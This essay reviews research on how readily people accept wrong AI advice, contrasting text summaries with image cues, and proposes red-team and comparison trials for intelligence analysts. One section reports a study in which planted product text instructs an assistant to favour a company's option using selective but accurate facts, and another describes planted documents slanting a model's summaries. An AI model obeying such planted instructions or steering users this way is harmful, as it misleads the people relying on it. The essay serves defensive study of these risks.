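People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. People who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers less than right ones, though their average trust in wrong answers was still above the midpoint of the scale. They may have done better only because their questions were easier. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

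The most persuasive explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone, as an intelligence assessment should. Readers following the usual advice to distrust emotional or flattering text would not have flagged them.

Fan and colleagues used only explanations that had passed a quality filter, and three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which is far from normal use. They measured trust, and the laptop experiment shows that people's actions can differ from their trust. The researchers planted no documents and gave participants no sources to consult.

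### The missing exercise

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, measured how planted text affected users' decisions, but the users were simulated by language models. An assistant built on GPT-5 recommended one of three options, and a company controlled only the text attached to its own product. That text contained instructions to favour the company's option and to justify it from what the assistant knew about the user, without changing the facts about any product. Six models, one of them also GPT-5, played the users. With the planted text, they approved the company's option more often in all 18 combinations of setting and simulated user, by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three settings.

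The researchers acknowledge that these rates do not describe real users, so this study did not measure the effect on people either. But the method deserves attention because nothing the assistant recommended had to be false. In intelligence work, a document could similarly lead a model to stress accurate reports of troop movements and pass over accurate reports that the troops are going home, and a fact-checker would find no errors in the summary.

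Four searches of the main online archive of computer-science preprints, covering 2025 and 2026, found no public exercise that measured how often intelligence analysts accept planted content passed on by a model. The searches did not cover the websites of governments, defence ministries, national AI institutes or news organisations, so a published exercise could exist there, and agencies may well have run secret ones. In their survey of 74 studies of open-source intelligence, Palmieri and colleagues similarly found that researchers had tested agentic systems only under benign conditions, even though the same literature documents ways of attacking them.

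Red-team exercises, in which a group plays the adversary, would be the natural way to fill the gap. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls on the US government to fund regular ones against leading AI companies, modelled on Eligible Receiver, a classified exercise in 1997. In that exercise, a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and showed that the defences were inadequate. The proposed exercises would test whether attackers can corrupt an AI system. Measuring how a corrupted system affects its readers would require a further stage, in which analysts work with the output and someone records what they accept.

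In a fairly simple exercise, 30 analysts might each work through a case file containing ten planted reports, while a second group does the same work without the model. At the rates in the invented example, planted reports would be retrieved 90 times out of 300, the model would repeat their claims 54 times, and analysts would accept 27 of those claims. The estimated acceptance rate would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, or somewhat more because each analyst contributes several answers. Even a fairly large exercise would therefore measure that rate only roughly.

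The organisers would also have to keep the false reports out of real work. Shah and Ozgur removed each planted article before the next run, which is easy on an artificial internet. On an agency's own system, a false report left in place by mistake could turn up months later in a genuine assessment, so the exercise would need a separate copy of the collection.

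## How the findings differ from those on image cueing

Psychologists studied image cueing long before language models could write summaries. In image cueing, a machine uses a mark, label or alert to show a viewer what or where something is in an image, for example by drawing a box around a vehicle in a satellite photograph. Those findings may not apply to text, because the two kinds of aid can mislead people in different ways.

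### Cues that draw the eye

Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, studied displays that overlay computer symbols on a person's view of the surroundings. Cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect called attentional tunnelling. The size of this effect depended on how reliable the cue was.

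In the missile case, software might draw a box around the covered launch pad. An analyst who studies the pad and overlooks an unboxed fuel truck at the edge of the photograph makes an omission error. If the software mistakes a shed for a launch pad and boxes it, an analyst who reports a pad makes a commission error.

The tasks in this research resembled a soldier's work more than an intelligence analyst's. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), sixteen military personnel looked for targets camouflaged in terrain while doing a second task related to navigation.

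### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Security researchers have since run two much larger experiments on identifying objects. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

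Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds to answer and with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. In the other rounds they got no advice and could not change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

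Participants saw a picture, but the advice was a written sentence, such as "A human analyst has identified the airplane as a friendly airplane." Nothing on the picture pointed to a feature such as a wing tip, so this was not strictly image cueing. The experiment tested whether people accept a short verdict about an image, and could not show whether a mark on the image makes them overlook something else.

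Participants changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice. They switched more often for the AI than for the human when the adviser was still being tested, but more often for the human when the adviser had been extensively tested. Switching after AI advice also varied with people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining familiarity, factual knowledge and experience. The table gives the predicted percentage of answers that people changed.

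| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Knowledge of AI | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience with AI | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| All three combined | 20 | 25 | 16 |

People with a little background in AI switched most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. However, only 25 of about 9,000 people reached the highest level of knowledge by answering both quiz questions correctly. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who know more may differ in other ways.

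Switching, like deference, includes taking good advice. Among participants who had done badly in practice, only about half of the least experienced used the advice accurately, compared with nearly 70% of the most experienced. The switching rates of 20% and 16% don't show that difference. Many participants were also close to guessing. The average score in practice was 2.65 out of five, and a coin flip would get 2.5. A person who is guessing loses little by taking someone else's answer.

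### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave 236 West Point cadets the same task in May 2025, with the same kind of picture and written advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted rate of switching to it was 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

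However, a person whose first answer was wrong could not switch to wrong advice. Every such round counts as resistance to the AI, though the participant agreed with it. The published practice scores, 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public, allow a rough estimate of how much this matters.

| What is counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
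| The same switches, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| The same switches, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong and the first answer was right (estimated) | 11% | 35% |
| Final answers that matched the wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (estimated) | 31% | 66% |

The third row is the second divided by the practice score, for example 8.3 / 0.77 for the cadets. The fourth adds the people who were wrong from the start, 23% of cadets and 48% of the public, assuming they all kept their answers. Both estimates also assume that people did as well under time pressure as in practice, which is generous. The fourth row comes closest to the over-reliance rate, but most of the cadets' 31% is mistakes they made before seeing any advice.

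The cadets do better on every measure. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public survey also dates from 2022, and the young people in it came from nine countries, so cadets and public differ in much more than training. The cadets' raw figure is based on only 20 switches.

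The cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when described as still undergoing testing. They switched about equally often for the AI and the human. The researchers regard this as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on better-tested advisers is sensible in general, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under both descriptions of testing.

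The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. That figure appears to include people who had already given the correct answer and kept it. The AI was correct in only about half of the rounds, so 45% would otherwise mean nearly everyone who got correct advice rejected it.

### Why 8%, 18% and 86% cannot be ranked

The cadets' 8%, the public's 18% and the 86% of choices in which Anthropic's analysts took their agent's side do not measure the same thing, so comparing them does not show that text is ten times as dangerous as an image.

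| Figure | Share of what | Expected without the AI's influence | What counted as acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (cadets) | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | Not measured | Changing a first answer to match wrong advice |
| 18% (public) | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | Not measured | Changing a first answer to match wrong advice |
| 86% (analysts) | Choices between two defensible methods | 50% | Taking the agent's side, with or without an earlier view |

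The cadets and the public can be compared with each other because they did the same task. The nearest equivalent for the analysts comes from those who had already taken a side when the agent opposed it, of whom 60% switched. That is well above the estimated 11% and 35% for people who gave up a right answer about an aircraft. But neither of the analysts' options was wrong, and they had spent time working with an agent that argued its case, whereas the cadets had read a sentence or two.

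The missing baseline also matters, because people sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one without any advice. Participants without advice in the aircraft experiments could not revise their answers, so those experiments could not measure how often this happens. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) has better comparisons. Clinicians received AI advice on all but one randomly selected case, which showed how they decided unaided. The researchers also simulated the scores that clinicians would have had if they had always followed the AI. Together, these comparisons show where the real decisions fall between independence and complete deference.

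With text, people can also reject an assistant's verdict but keep most of its wording. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted findings for analysts who investigate computer-security alerts. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as benign and left 12 as uncertain, so they changed the verdict in 28 cases. Yet they kept most of the drafted text. The median score for reuse of the draft was 96.4% even when only the assistant or only the analyst was uncertain.

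Those staff rejected the machine's verdict but kept its wording, so whether they deferred to it depends on which of the two counts as acceptance. An intelligence analyst might similarly change "likely" to "unlikely" in a draft but leave in a false detail about fuel two paragraphs later. This could not happen in the aircraft task, where participants had only one word to accept or reject.

### Marks and sentences compared

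Text and image aids differ in at least five ways that could affect how often people accept errors, but experiments directly support only one of them, and only in part.

| Image aid | Text aid | Evidence that the difference affects acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| One label, right or wrong | Many claims, a few of them wrong | Inferred |
| The object is in view | The reader has to open the source | Inferred, though effort matters within each kind of task |
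| A name or a mark | An argument | Partly supported by an experiment with X-rays |
| The viewer overlooks an unmarked object | The summary leaves out a fact | Inferred, though omission errors occur with both |
| The viewer knows they changed an answer | The reader may adopt reasons without noticing | Inferred |

The evidence on arguments comes from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), the closest thing to an experiment that varied text and image aids within one design. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays. An AI named a single finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the finding alone, 20 with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both.

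When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation were less accurate than people who saw the heat map (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3 points). They also agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text did no harm on average, because agreeing more readily also helped when the AI was right. Text was most misleading when it contained mostly accurate medical information but supported a wrong finding. People were then about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. A draft judgment could mislead in the same way by citing accurate reports of fuel and cancelled leave to predict a test that nobody has planned.

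The differences are modest, and the p-values are mostly just below 0.05 before correction for multiple comparisons. The AI's advice was also the same short label in every condition, and every participant could see the X-ray. Kayser and colleagues therefore compared ways of explaining a verdict about an image, and did not compare a marked image with a summary of documents.

The number of errors greatly affects the chance of missing at least one, even if readers are equally careful with each. Suppose a person catches any given error 80% of the time. With one wrong label, the chance of missing it is 20%. With 11 errors in a summary, as in the sneezing experiment, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%, if the person catches each one independently. This is only a calculation, and none of these experiments varied the number of errors to test it. The effect could be smaller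 if catching one error makes a reader suspicious of the rest.

A visible target is easier to check, and difficulty seems to matter. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Workers checking emissions figures rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection took more effort. But each study used only one kind of material. An image can be impossible to check, as in Horowitz and Kahn's rounds where one of the aircraft's identifying features was completely hidden, and a short extract can be quicker to check than a blurred photograph.

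People make omission errors with both image cues and text aids. Yeh found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, and specialists marking up text missed more items where the software made no suggestion. Omissions from text are plausibly worse, because a colleague can still spot an unmarked truck in the photograph, while an intercepted call left out of a summary can't be found by reading it. But neither aircraft experiment could measure omission errors, and Kayser and colleagues asked participants only about the finding that the AI had named.

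People may also be less aware of being influenced by text than by cues on an image. In the aircraft task, the screen reminded participants of their first answer before they confirmed or changed it, so anyone who switched would almost certainly have noticed. Someone reading an argument gets no such reminder. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. The AI had more influence when it tailored its argument to the user's circumstances, but people did not rate it as more trustworthy, competent or correct. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also misjudged how much their agent had influenced them.

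Neither of those experiments included an image aid, and the aircraft experiments did not measure whether people thought the advice had influenced them. Kayser and colleagues compared written and image explanations directly on a related point. Their participants judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate on average than the AI with written explanations, although both were right equally often. They also ranked the written explanations first and the heat maps last, below no explanation. Text therefore made the same AI seem better, but this does not show that people were unaware of having followed it.

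### A trial that could settle the comparison

To compare the two kinds of aid fairly, researchers would need to present the same false claim both as a short label and as a paragraph of argument. The claim might be that a fuel truck stood beside the launch pad on Tuesday, and analysts would check it against a satellite photograph in some cases and a written report in others. Testing all four combinations would separate the effect of the material from the effect of the wording, which the X-ray experiment could not do because all its material was images.

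The photographs and reports would have to be equally hard, which the researchers could establish by having other analysts work through them unaided. A check would also have to take the same time for both. In a second round, the researchers could let that time vary to see how much of any difference between images and text comes from the effort of opening a source.

Each analyst would record an answer before and after seeing the aid. In some cases they would get no aid but could still revise their answer. The main measure would be how much a wrong aid raised the error rate. To cover omission errors, some aids would leave out an object or fact that changes the answer. At the end, analysts would estimate how often the aid had changed their minds, and the researchers would compare those estimates with the recorded answers.

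The study would need a large but feasible number of answers. Suppose analysts get 20% of cases wrong unaided, 30% with a wrong label on a photograph and 40% with a wrong argument about a report. The wrong argument then raises the error rate by 10 points more than the wrong label does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 600 answers in each of four groups: photographs with and without a wrong label, and reports with and without a wrong argument. Sixty analysts could supply these by answering ten cases in each group, though the number needed would vary somewhat with how much individual analysts differ.

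The aid would also have to be right most of the time, or analysts would soon learn to ignore it. If it were right in 70% of cases, as in the X-ray experiment, each analyst would see about 47 cases with a right aid, 20 with a wrong one and 20 with none. The total of 87 is close to the 80 X-rays that each of Kayser and colleagues' participants read. Testing every combination of material and wording would take more cases. An agency with only 20 analysts to spare could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more, so it could miss a smaller gap between image and text aids.
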